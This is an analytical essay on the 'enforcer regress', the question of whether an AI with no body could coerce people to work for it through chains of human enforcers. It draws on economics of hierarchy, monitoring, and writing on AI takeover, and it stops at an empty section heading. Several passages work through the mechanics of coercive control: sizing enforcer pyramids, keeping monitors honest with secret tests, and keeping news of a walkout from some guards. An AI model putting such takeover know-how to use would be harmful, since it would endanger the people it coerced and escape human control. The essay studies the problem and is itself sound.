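# Whether an AI without a body could end the regress of enforcers

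## What is the enforcer regress, and why would it bind an AI without a body?

The enforcer regress is an argument about whether an artificial intelligence with no robots could rule people by force. Such an AI could use physical force only through other people. Those enforcers might also refuse to obey, so they would need enforcers of their own, who would need enforcers in turn, with no obvious end. If the argument works, an AI that still depends on human labour cannot force people to keep working for it, which rules out one way an AI might take power from humans.

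Suppose an AI running on a data centre's servers orders a technician to replace a failed cooling pump, and the technician refuses. The AI can plead, offer a bonus, or threaten to send an embarrassing email to the technician's family, and any of these may work. If they do not, the servers will overheat unless someone turns up in person and makes refusing worse for the technician than obeying. So the AI sends a security guard, but then it has the same problem with the guard, who may side with the technician or take the fee and do nothing.

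### The argument in premises

An enforcer is a person or machine that makes others obey by monitoring them, sanctioning them, or both. Monitoring means finding out whether someone obeyed, and a sanction is a harm or loss imposed on someone who did not. A bodiless AI coercer is an AI that can communicate, plan, move money and act on computers, but controls no physical force of its own. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), following the philosopher Robert Nozick, defines coercion as restricting someone's choices by force, or by a threat to make them worse off if they choose anything else. Such a threat works only if it endangers something the person values.

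With these terms the regress has six premises.

1. The AI needs work that only people can do, and some of the people it needs refuse.
2. People who refuse will obey only if enforcers monitor and sanction them.
3. The AI controls no physical force, so all of its enforcers are human.
4. Every human enforcer will shirk or defect unless a further enforcer secures their obedience.
5. Enforcement never runs in a circle, so nobody stands above themselves in the chain, even indirectly.
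6. There are only finitely many people.

Conclusion: the AI cannot secure the obedience of anyone who refuses.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The chain runs from the technician to the guard, then to whoever makes the guard obey, and so on. By premise 4, there is always another person in the chain, and by premise 5, it never returns to someone already in it. The chain must therefore include infinitely many people, which contradicts premise 6. Anyone who thinks a bodiless AI could coerce people has to reject a premise, most plausibly 3, 4 or 5. Premise 3 fails if software, weapons or robots can do the punishing. Premise 5 fails if the coerced can police one another.

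The argument depends most on premise 4, whose plausibility depends on why the enforcer serves. A paid enforcer works for money or some other benefit, and has a reason to collect it while doing as little as possible. A deceived enforcer has a false belief about whom they serve or what the work is for, and would stop on learning the truth. A coerced enforcer acts from fear of a sanction, which somebody must be able to impose. Premise 4 is true almost by definition for coerced enforcers, but for paid and deceived ones it is a doubtful claim about how people behave, since plenty of night guards do honest work for wages with nobody threatening them. The premise also leaves out anyone who would serve the AI gladly.

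A chain terminates if it has a finite number of links and its last link, the enforcer at the top, holds without a further human enforcer. If the last link does not hold, the links below it can fail too. A top enforcer who fears nothing has no reason to punish the enforcer below for leniency. That enforcer, knowing this, has no reason to punish the next one, and eventually the technician can leave without being punished. But this depends on what people know. A guard who wrongly believes that the supervisor is watching will go on obeying, perhaps for years.

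### From Juvenal to Hurwicz

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked "Who will guard the guards themselves?" when writing about a husband who puts his wife under guard because he distrusts her. Juvenal's point was that the husband cannot trust the guards either. Plato had taken the opposite view about 500 years earlier. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that guardians of the city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

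In *Part II* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign must have the people taught the grounds of its rights, because no "terrour of legal punishment" can maintain those rights. A law against rebellion binds only people who already think they ought to keep their word to the sovereign. In terms of the regress, Hobbes ended the chain of enforcers with a belief because he saw that another punishment would not end it.

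The economist Leonid Hurwicz turned Juvenal's line into a regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). First-level guardians watch the wives. If those guardians need watching, there must be second-level guardians, who need watching as well. Hurwicz noted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", so enforcement seems impossible. He added that having each guardian watch several people does not necessarily solve the problem, because the capacity for guarding may still run out.

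In his lecture, Hurwicz separated the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every move a person could actually make. Enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz denied that such an equilibrium enforces itself, because the usual argument for self-enforcement compares legal moves only with other legal moves and leaves out cheating. An AI could design a pay scheme under which no guard at the data centre gains by turning up late or sleeping on duty, but the scheme would still collapse if a guard could gain by cutting the power cable.

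Hurwicz thought the regress could be avoided. He relied on what he called casual empiricism, or observation without statistics, to conclude that many rules are enforced tolerably well. He mentioned purely mechanical punishments, guardians whose own ethics keep them honest, and guards who watch one another in a circle, but he gave most attention to self-interest inside institutions. If officials and their supervisors are both corrupt, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the supervisors a reason to stop the officials' corruption. In another of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up through their superiors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting. The sting advanced the careers of the officials who ran it, so enforcement did not depend on their ethics.

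These two cases help an AI less than they help a republic. Voters can serve as the top guardians because they want the law to work, but the people under a coercive AI want its orders to fail, so giving them the power to dismiss its enforcers would end the coercion. The sting worked because its organisers expected an institution to keep rewarding them and could have people arrested and prosecuted. An AI could also promise careers, but the promise would be worth something only if other people kept obeying, which is what the AI was trying to secure.

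### What a tyrant has and an AI lacks

If the regress bound everyone, there would have been no tyrants. Human rulers have depended on guards who could have turned on them, yet some of those rulers died of natural causes. So at least one premise of the argument must be false for human tyrants, and the argument applies to a bodiless AI only if that premise is true for the AI.

It has some chance because a tyrant differs from an AI without a body in two ways. First, a tyrant can use force himself. One man with a pistol can do little against a country, but he needs no one else to pull the trigger, and across a table he can frighten the one officer who commands the rest. Second, a tyrant has companions: brothers, old comrades, and people who joined before there was any pay or punishment and who expect to hang with him if he falls. A human leader who plans a coup has to win human supporters, as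 Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recognises, but he can win them face to face, and they may stay loyal without anyone forcing them.

An AI without a body starts with neither. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) said that AI systems could not yet use violence or credibly threaten it, but warned that control of robotic arms or cars could change this. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues more broadly in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that a rogue AI would begin at a huge material disadvantage to governments and large companies, and that intelligence alone would not make up the difference. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win a world war, but neither gained political power from it. The leaders who controlled the factories and armies also kept control of the war effort.

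Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a system without physical embodiment. It can run as millions of copies, work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and use any interface available to a remote worker. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the fear that such a system could take over the world. He replies that the AI could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or build its own robots. He adds that it may not need a physical presence at all, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

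The second reply is true, and it weakens any argument that rests only on distance, but it does less to answer the regress. A warehouse worker who has never met the company's owner works for wages under a contract, and the courts and police who enforce that contract are other people with bodies. Command at a distance is ordinary where such enforcers exist and support the person giving orders. Courts and police would oppose an AI that coerced people against the law, unless it had already taken control of them.

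An AI that fits Amodei's definition would probably find monitoring easy, since millions of tireless copies could read every message and watch every camera feed they had access to. Its means of punishing people would be more limited. Human tyrants often have the opposite problem, with plenty of men who can hurt people but too little information about whom to hurt.

### How many people an AI needs

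None of this would matter to an AI that could do without people. Such an AI would be self-sufficient, meaning it could maintain and expand its hardware, power and supply chain with no human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her test is to imagine that every human dropped dead. To stay switched on, the AIs would have to continually repair power plants, buildings and chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations, using robots for the physical work.

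In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years, and allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that the problem is the AI that controls them, which is improving fast, while Lee has doubts about their hands, batteries and repair costs. They disagree much less about the present. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population, and Lee did not dispute this. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production and count them.

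Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very salient in takeover scenarios. The regress gives a reason to treat the two groups separately, because willing defectors need no enforcer, but coerced people need at least one, and we then have to ask why that enforcer complies.

Lee doubts that the number can fall so low, because the remaining jobs are scattered. Machines may do 99% of a task and still need a person to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect a fibre. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee was talking about labour, but enforcers would have to be scattered too, because a guard in Virginia can't make a miner in Chile go back to work.

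Cotra also asked Lee about a halfway stage, in which an AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces and do unskilled physical work. Lee agreed that a society could run like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, far more than the thousand Cotra had suggested. He also did not think people would put up with it, or at least hoped not. He gave no mechanism for the refusal, but the enforcer regress would be one. The AI would need someone to make each person who refused obey, and the people nearby would also be wearing earpieces and could refuse too.

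The tens of millions already work for wages, though, so an AI that kept paying them would not have to force most of them to work. The regress begins only with those who refuse, and how many refuse depends on what they know. A miner ordinarily has no particular reason to care which data centre the quartz ends up in, but might care very much after hearing that an AI has seized power.

### Who does the enforcing in writing on AI risk

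People who write about AI takeover often note that an AI would need human help, but they say less about what happens when the helpers refuse.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that until robots are as dexterous and commonplace as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world and on human industry for its energy and hardware. In their scenario, the AI covertly influences leaders and public opinion, pays individuals and companies for tasks, steals money, and collects blackmail material. They argue that in a strict hierarchy, the AI need only influence the people at the top, who then influence those beneath them. For example, it might persuade a dictator to serve its ends in exchange for technology or political advantage.

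This is a serious answer to the regress, because the AI would rely on a chain of enforcers that already exists. But in discussing persuasion and human labour, they do not say who would enforce the bargain if the dictator backed out, or why the dictator's officers would keep obeying if they found out about it. Cotra's post has a similar gap. She thinks AIs might coerce some humans into providing infrastructure, and might keep robust control of the world while still needing humans for physical work, but she does not say who would do the coercing.

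The economist Henry Thompson comes closest to a theory of an AI that lives off human labour, in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first version 2025). Thompson asks what a superintelligence with no regard for human welfare would do to people who own something it wants, such as zinc. In the version where people can neither punish it nor flee, it has three options. Stealing everything brings a large amount *S* once and a small amount *s* in every later period, because people who have lost everything produce little. Taxing brings a moderate amount *T* in every period. Trading brings the least, *E*, because the AI has to pay. So *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*.

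Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The AI taxes if δ is at least one half, given invented payoffs of 10 for *S*, 6 for *T*, 2 for *s* and 1 for *E*. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient, and concludes that it would rule as a "rational autocrat". He mentions slavery only in his conclusion, where he treats it as the same case. A patient owner would feed, heal and educate its human assets as far as this raised their output.

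Nobody in the model collects the tax. Thompson says that his superintelligence is implicitly strong enough to control any sub-agents, and people in this version of the game have no moves. That is a fair assumption for the all-powerful machine he has in mind, but whether a bodiless AI coercer could control its collectors is the question at issue. Suppose that keeping the collectors obedient costs *c* in each period. Taxing then yields *T* − *c*, which beats trading only if *c* is less than *T* − *E*, or 5 in the invented example. Above that, even an entirely selfish AI does better by paying people. If the regress argument is right, no finite spending makes the collectors dependable, and the AI has to trade or find another way to get the work done.

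No paper published by early December 2026 seems to set out the whole regress for an AI. Thompson cites a related 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI trying to seize all resources might hold back because it could lose control of the other AIs it delegated the job to. Carl Shulman came closer to naming human enforcers in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it plausible, as one of several routes to takeover, that human factions would do much of the subjugating. He also described how surveillance could hold people down afterwards, but did not discuss who would control the factions.

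### Three tests for ending the chain

Anyone who thinks a bodiless AI could coerce people has to explain where the chain of enforcers stops. The explanation works only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

- **Is the number of enforcers finite?** It also has to be a number of people whom the AI could actually find, reach and direct.
- **Does the last link hold without another human enforcer?** The last link may be a person, a group or a device, but something other than one more guard has to explain why it does not give way.
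- **Does it go on holding once people learn whom they serve?** The enforcers will talk to one another, and to the people they are enforcing against.

An arrangement can pass the first two and fail the third. Suppose the guard in the data centre believes that a bank owns the servers and that his orders come from its head of security. He likes the job and keeps the technician at work without anyone forcing him to. No second enforcer is needed, but the arrangement lasts only until the technician tells the guard who is really giving the orders.

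## Must the pyramid of enforcers keep growing?

The pyramid of enforcers narrows as it rises, because one guard can watch more than one technician. If each enforcer keeps ten people obedient, each layer needs only a tenth as many people as the layer below it. An AI could therefore need many layers of enforcers without needing an impossible number of people.

### Counting the enforcers

Call the number of workers *N* and the span of control *s*, meaning the number of people one enforcer can keep obedient. The workers need *N*/*s* enforcers, who need *N*/*s*² enforcers of their own, and so on. If *s* is greater than 1, each layer is smaller than the one below, and even an endless series of layers has a finite sum:

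*N*/*s* + *N*/*s*² + *N*/*s*³ + … = *N*/(*s* − 1).

If each enforcer can oversee ten people, a million workers need 100,000 enforcers, who in turn need 10,000, then 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. That makes 111,111 enforcers in six layers, or one for every nine workers. If each can oversee only five, the total rises to about 250,000, in nine layers. A thousand workers need 111 enforcers at ten people each. If tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, as Cotra guesses, the number of enforcers to recruit would be in the millions, which is large but finite.

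The formula also shows when the capacity for guarding runs out, as Hurwicz warned it might. With a span of two, half the people in the arrangement are enforcers. With a span of one, every person needs their own enforcer, so the layers never shrink and no finite population is large enough. The layers keep growing only if the span is below one, meaning that each prisoner needs more than one guard and so does each guard.

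A constant span is a simplification. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* presents a model in which spans should widen towards the bottom to minimise the cost of wages and delayed decisions. Suppose each enforcer in the lowest layer handles 20 workers and each enforcer higher up handles five people. A million workers then need 50,000 enforcers in the lowest layer and about 12,500 above it. The lowest layer usually contains most of the enforcers, so an AI that wanted fewer of them would do best to widen the span there.

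The endless series and a pyramid of real people differ only at the top. With a span of ten, the sixth layer is one person. The series continues with a tenth of a person, then a hundredth, and all the layers after the sixth add up to about 0.11 of a person. But even a part-time enforcer is a whole person who might refuse. If everyone needs a further enforcer, the person in the sixth layer needs one too, and so on without end. The pyramid has a finite size if something other than a further enforcer keeps the person at the top obedient. Otherwise, recruiting more people won't help. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie described tyranny as a pyramid of this kind in the sixteenth century.

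### What each layer loses

The sum treats every enforcer as perfectly reliable. Suppose instead that each link between a superior and a subordinate works 90% of the time. In the pyramid of a million, six links connect the top enforcer to a worker, so an order reaches the worker with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. A truthful report must go back up through the same six links, so the round trip succeeds only 28% of the time.

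The economist Oliver Williamson called this control loss in 1967 and used it to explain why firms do not grow for ever. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. As evidence that messages decay, he cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes one in which eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson also quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were especially likely to operate in "purely imaginary worlds".

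Narrower spans allow closer supervision but require more layers. With a span of five, an order to a million workers passes through nine links. If each link is 90% reliable, the order gets through 39% of the time. If closer supervision raises each link's reliability to 95%, the order gets through 63% of the time, more often than in the wider pyramid. The two pyramids perform equally well when each link in the narrower one is about 93% reliable.

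Mookherjee's *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) sets out the simplest version of Williamson's model. A firm with *n* levels, counting the owner and the workers, has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ workers. If *a* is the fraction of control that survives each link, output is (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹. A new layer multiplies the workforce by *s*, but output only by *as*. The wage bill grows about as fast as the workforce, so each new layer lowers output per unit of wages, and beyond some size expansion is no longer profitable. Williamson assumed *a* rather than deriving it from anyone's reasons for shirking.

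His limit applies to profit, and a coercer might tolerate a much lower yield than a firm could. At 90% per link, a million workers do the work of about 530,000 perfectly controlled ones, and ten million workers, under one more layer, do the work of about 4.8 million. An AI that gave its workers little more than food might think the larger pyramid well worth having despite the waste.

An AI could also avoid much of the garbling by speaking to every worker through an earpiece, in the same words, and hearing each reply directly. But links can also fail because an enforcer understands an order and ignores it. If one enforcer in ten does that, on average 47% of workers will have at least one such enforcer above them. Failures near the top matter most, since each of the ten enforcers just below the top one has 100,000 workers below them.

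### When supervision can grow without limit

The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz studied this wilful kind of failure in 1978. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, workers and supervisors are alike and all dislike effort. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, and the more time they spend on each one, the more likely they are to learn how much that person worked. Anyone caught idling loses pay for the idle time, and anyone not checked receives full pay. Supervisors report honestly.

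An owner who supervises alone can employ only a limited number of people, because each new worker lowers everyone's chance of being checked, and when that chance falls too low, nobody works. But the owner can hire supervisors and check them in the same way. If people in every layer have the same wage and the same chance of being checked as workers in a one-layer firm, they work just as hard. Calvo and Wellisz showed that profit can then grow without limit as the owner adds layers, provided that the owner of a one-layer firm earns more by supervising workers than by working alone.

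Their result depends on workers not knowing when they will be checked. If they know exactly when, they work only at those times. To get half a week's work from each of a million people, supervisors must watch for a total of half a million weeks every week. Someone has to watch the supervisors for just as long, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week of time per week. The span of control is then effectively one. Random checks raise it above one, because a worker who might be watched at any moment has a reason to keep working.

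Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the no-limit result. They think it needs bold extra assumptions, and they cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. But Mookherjee found that it holds under many changes that make the model more realistic. In one later model the owner judges supervisors by their workers' output, and in another the supervisors' areas overlap so the owner can compare their reports. The critics mainly worry about garbled information, which better incentives do not fix. Idleness and disobedience matter more for an AI that can talk to everybody directly, and the no-limit result is the better guide to those problems.

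The scarce resource in Calvo and Wellisz's model is the owner's time. An AI that runs as millions of copies has plenty of time, and with enough cameras it could watch every worker all week without relying on surprise checks. It would have more trouble with the model's assumptions that everyone has agreed to work for the firm because the job is at least as good as the alternatives, and that the only punishment is lost pay. An AI could easily withhold pay, but a worker who wants to leave may not care.

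*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian 1994) uses a harsher punishment, in which anyone found shirking gets no wage. If a supervisor with *s* subordinates can check each of them with probability 1/*s*, an idler expects to lose only 1/*s* of the wage. The wage must then be at least *s* times the cost of the effort, or ten times for a supervisor with ten subordinates. A coercer could use punishment in place of high wages, and the arithmetic would be similar. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the punishment has to be at least ten times as bad as the work. Doubling the number of subordinates per supervisor roughly halves the number of enforcers but doubles the punishment that somebody must be willing to inflict.

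Qian also made the firm's revenue depend on the effort of every layer multiplied together. The firm can still grow without limit if people either work fully or not at all, but if nobody can be brought to full effort, the product shrinks towards zero as layers are added, which limits the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's effort should count beyond its influence on the people below. Qian's more useful finding here is that as the hierarchy grows, the workers exert less effort and earn less, while the top managers work harder and earn more. Even among people who are there by choice, those near the top are the most expensive to motivate.

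### Who monitors the monitor?

In all these models the pyramid ends with an owner who needs no supervisor. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, explain why an owner might not need one. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man contributed, so each can slack and let the other bear part of the loss. A specialist monitor could watch how quickly they move and how many cigarette breaks they take, but the monitor could slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to let the monitor keep whatever the team earns after everyone else has received their agreed pay, so that a monitor who lets the men idle earns less.

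An AI could fill this role for a workforce that it pays. It would keep the surplus as electricity, chips or cash, so it would have its own reason to watch closely, and nobody would have to make sure that it did. But Alchian and Demsetz deny that an employer has any special power to command. An employer can fire people or take them to court, just as a customer can stop buying from a grocer or sue over bad food. Threatening to fire someone who is trying to leave is useless, and an AI that had seized power illegally could hardly expect the courts to help.

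The AI could instead let a human enforcer keep the surplus. Suppose the commander of a quartz mine must deliver 100 tonnes a day to the AI and may keep everything beyond that. The commander then has good reason to drive the miners hard, even when nobody is watching the commander. But the commander could also keep the 100 tonnes owed to the AI. Giving an enforcer the surplus discourages shirking, the problem Alchian and Demsetz set out to solve, but it does not stop an enforcer with armed men from taking over the mine.

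In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, final version 2012), Rahman ends the chain of monitors with secret tests. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

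The same idea works on a monitor who watches a worker, whom Rahman calls Robinson and Friday. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to idle, and pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction. Suppose Friday is told to idle one time in ten, and watching him costs Robinson effort worth $1. The owner pays Robinson $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting idleness. If Robinson watches, he earns an average of 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10, or $2. If he doesn't watch and always gives the same report, he averages $1. The extra dollar exactly covers his effort, and slightly higher payments make watching the better choice. To avoid wasting Friday's labour, the owner can replace idling with a harmless signal, such as a change of socks.

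Rahman uses this to answer a regress. Suppose Robinson finds a way to slack that no test can detect. This way of slacking must produce the same evidence as proper monitoring whatever Friday does, so Robinson still catches Friday's shirking, and the owner can let him slack in this way. Robinson might find an undetectable way to slack on that as well, but if he has finitely many options, the sequence ends under reasonable conditions.

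Organisations already use such tests. American airport security staff see fake images of bombs on their screens. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. An AI could do this on a far larger scale, giving each of a million people a different secret instruction and remembering every correct answer. It would also test more consistently than a human manager, who might get bored or make friends with the staff.

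People can defeat the tests by talking to each other. If Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, Robinson can report correctly without watching, and Rahman acknowledges that the contract does not withstand such collusion. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole studied a related problem, in which a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence. In Mookherjee's account, the employer can respond by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence and by reducing what the worker stands to gain from hiding it. Coercion conflicts with the second remedy, because a worker who faces a beating will offer a supervisor much more for silence than one who faces the loss of a bonus. The heavy punishments that make wide spans possible therefore also make collusion more tempting.

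Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose randomising the monitor's rewards so that a worker who wants to offer a bribe does not know how large it must be. They find that this can help, but whether it is the best policy depends on what each side already knows about the other. An AI could easily randomise rewards and listen for people sharing information, though they could still talk out of range of its microphones.

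Secret tests can give an AI accurate reports without another layer of people to check the reporters. But Rahman's monitor accepts the contract because the owner can be relied on to pay, and loses that pay for failing. An AI would learn from the tests that a guard had let a technician go, but the tests would not make the guard bring the technician back.

### Can AI replace the supervisors?

An AI that watched everyone directly could replace most of the people in the pyramid whose job is to find things out. Cost would probably not be an obstacle. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an online experiment that required grading several thousand picture captions. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on the grading, at a total cost of $6,480. Grading the captions with AI cost $11.67, plus a day for one researcher to write and run the program.

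The experiment tested whether people work differently when they know a machine will judge them. The researchers told 103 people that a graduate student would grade their captions and 105 people that ChatGPT would. Everyone could earn a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Those who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, but spent less time on them. After adjusting for length, the quality of their captions was lower by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether humans or an AI rated them. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by how often they pasted in text. The experiment used GPT-4o in November 2024, and a newer model might be harder to fool. But the participants changed their behaviour before receiving any grades, because of who they thought would grade them.

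Employers have widely adopted AI monitoring. Burger King has announced headsets with a chatbot that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", and Amazon continuously tracks many warehouse workers through scanners, badge swipes and software, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). But König's review of the research, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), found that monitoring appears to have no overall effect on performance. This is evidence against the idea that watching people is enough to make them work. It is weaker evidence about coercion, because the worst an ordinary employer can do with the data is dismiss someone, and a worker under threat of violence might respond very differently.

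Surveillance can also provoke the disobedience it is meant to detect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people view surveillance by machines more negatively than surveillance by humans. It also describes a 2019 study by Yost and colleagues, who found that electronic surveillance produced resistance, which was associated with stronger intentions to do things that harm the employer. Employees may not act on those intentions, but an AI that relied on cameras would still have to account for the people they might turn against it.

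AI does better at finding known people in a crowd. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that in a year the London force scanned more than three million faces, had 10 false alerts and made 962 arrests. The false alert rate was 0.0003%, which leaves out any wanted people the cameras failed to recognise. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* notes that eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, and that the force said the sample was too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant.

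Facial recognition results depend on who walks past the cameras. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned over 500,000 faces, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Matching a face to a list is also simpler than deciding whether a technician is repairing a pump slowly on purpose. An AI that punished sabotage would need to make the second kind of judgement all day, about people with good reason to hide what they were doing.

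### The people who carry out the punishment

London's police still need officers to arrest the people their facial recognition cameras flag. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the force fixed cameras to lampposts and watched the feeds remotely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. Earlier cameras were mounted on vans and worked only with officers inside. The lamppost cameras needed no van, but police switched them on only when officers were on the ground, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in South London leads to 100 arrests*. Trained officers also review every alert before anyone acts on it, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

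Suppose, for illustration, that an AI watches a million workers perfectly and 0.1% of them disobey on a given day, leaving it 1,000 cases to deal with. If a team of four people can handle two cases a day, the AI needs 500 teams, or 2,000 people. That is less than 2% of the 111,111 enforcers in the pyramid with a span of ten.

The 2,000 enforcers might disobey too. If they do so at the same rate as the workers, and each layer of enforcers needs further teams to police it, the total comes from the same formula as before. A team of four handles two cases a day, so each daily case requires two enforcers, and the span of control is 1/(2*d*), where *d* is the share of people who disobey each day. If 0.1% disobey each day, the span is 500.

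| Share disobeying each day | Cases among a million workers | People needed to handle them | Total with enforcers for the enforcers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,004 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,408 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 111,111 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | No finite number |

If 5% refuse, the AI has a span of ten and needs as many enforcers as the original pyramid, even though it watches everyone perfectly. If 50% refuse, the span falls to one and the total number of enforcers never converges. Direct monitoring therefore greatly reduces the number of enforcers needed when almost everyone obeys, but makes little difference when many refuse.

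The AI's mistakes increase the number of enforcers it needs. If it wrongly flags 1% of obedient workers each day, it sends teams after about 10,000 innocent people as well as the 1,000 who disobeyed, which takes roughly 22,000 enforcers. It would flag only about three innocent people a day at the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate, but that rate is for recognising faces, not detecting disobedience. Punishing the innocent also weakens the threat, because obeying no longer keeps a worker safe.

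Two cases a day is a generous assumption for a workforce scattered among mines, power stations and data centres. A team that drives six hours to reach one technician will not deal with another that day. If each team handles only one case every two days, the figures in the third column quadruple.

The share who disobey also depends on what the workers expect to happen to them. With 1,000 cases, 2,000 enforcers can visit everyone who refuses. If 10,000 people refuse on the same day, the teams can reach only one in ten of them, and if 100,000 refuse, one in a hundred. Each person who joins makes refusal safer for the others, so a threat that works against a few isolated technicians can fail once they know many others will refuse with them. The AI could keep more teams in reserve, but it would have to make those people obey as well.

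## Can the enforcers be made to police one another?

If enforcers are arranged in a pyramid, no one guards the person at the top. Arranging them in a ring gives every enforcer a watcher, and three people are enough. In an example from Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, guard 1 watches both a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

Such a ring is a case of mutual enforcement, in which the people under coercion punish one another. It contradicts premise 5 of the regress, that enforcement never runs in a circle. But Hurwicz said the circle works provided that watching people actually makes them behave honestly. Guard 2 might see guard 1 pocket a coin and do nothing. Whether guard 2 acts may depend on what guard 2 expects from guard 3, who has the same worry about guard 1.

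The philosopher Gregory Kavka applied this idea to tyranny in *Rule by Fear* (1983). Subjects could obey a tyrant whom none of them supports, because each fears that the others would punish disobedience, and the others would do so because they are afraid too. The tyrant could be old, weak or hidden in a palace, since the subjects' beliefs about one another keep them obedient. This makes it the most promising kind of tyranny for an AI with no body and no supporters.

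### When does a guard do the job?

Suppose a guard loses 2 by doing a day's duty, through effort and the unpleasantness of punishing a colleague. The penalty for neglecting the duty is 10, and *q* is the chance that the next guard imposes it. A guard who neglects the duty therefore loses 10*q* on average, which is more than 2 when *q* is above 20%, so complying is better above that point.

If every guard enforces, *q* is 100% and the penalty for neglect is 10, so everyone does their duty. If nobody enforces, *q* and the penalty are both zero, so nobody does. Both outcomes sustain themselves because no guard can gain by being the only one to change. When guards expect a level of enforcement between these extremes, a small change in their expectations can tip the whole ring into compliance or revolt.

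A ring can do without a top enforcer, but that doesn't explain how it starts or why it would survive a shock. Suppose guard 2 walks out. Guard 3 is supposed to punish guard 2, and if that happens at once, the ring recovers. But guard 1 no longer has a watcher and may stop working too. Guard 3 would then have no watcher either, and so no reason to punish guard 2, and the whole ring would collapse. An AI could make recovery more likely by alerting guard 3 within seconds and keeping the news from guard 1.

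The AI could also order a harsher penalty. With a penalty of 100, a guard would comply at any *q* above 2%. But a guard who would report a colleague to be fined might refuse to break the colleague's leg. If the harsher penalty raises the burden of the duty from 2 to 20, the threshold returns to 20%.

Another difficulty is that all three guards would prefer the ring to collapse, since each loses 2 a day if they all comply and nothing if they all neglect their duty. In a village that punishes theft, by contrast, most people are better off if the punishment continues. Most research on mutual punishment is about groups like the village, so its results apply only partly to coerced guards.

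### Punishing people who fail to punish

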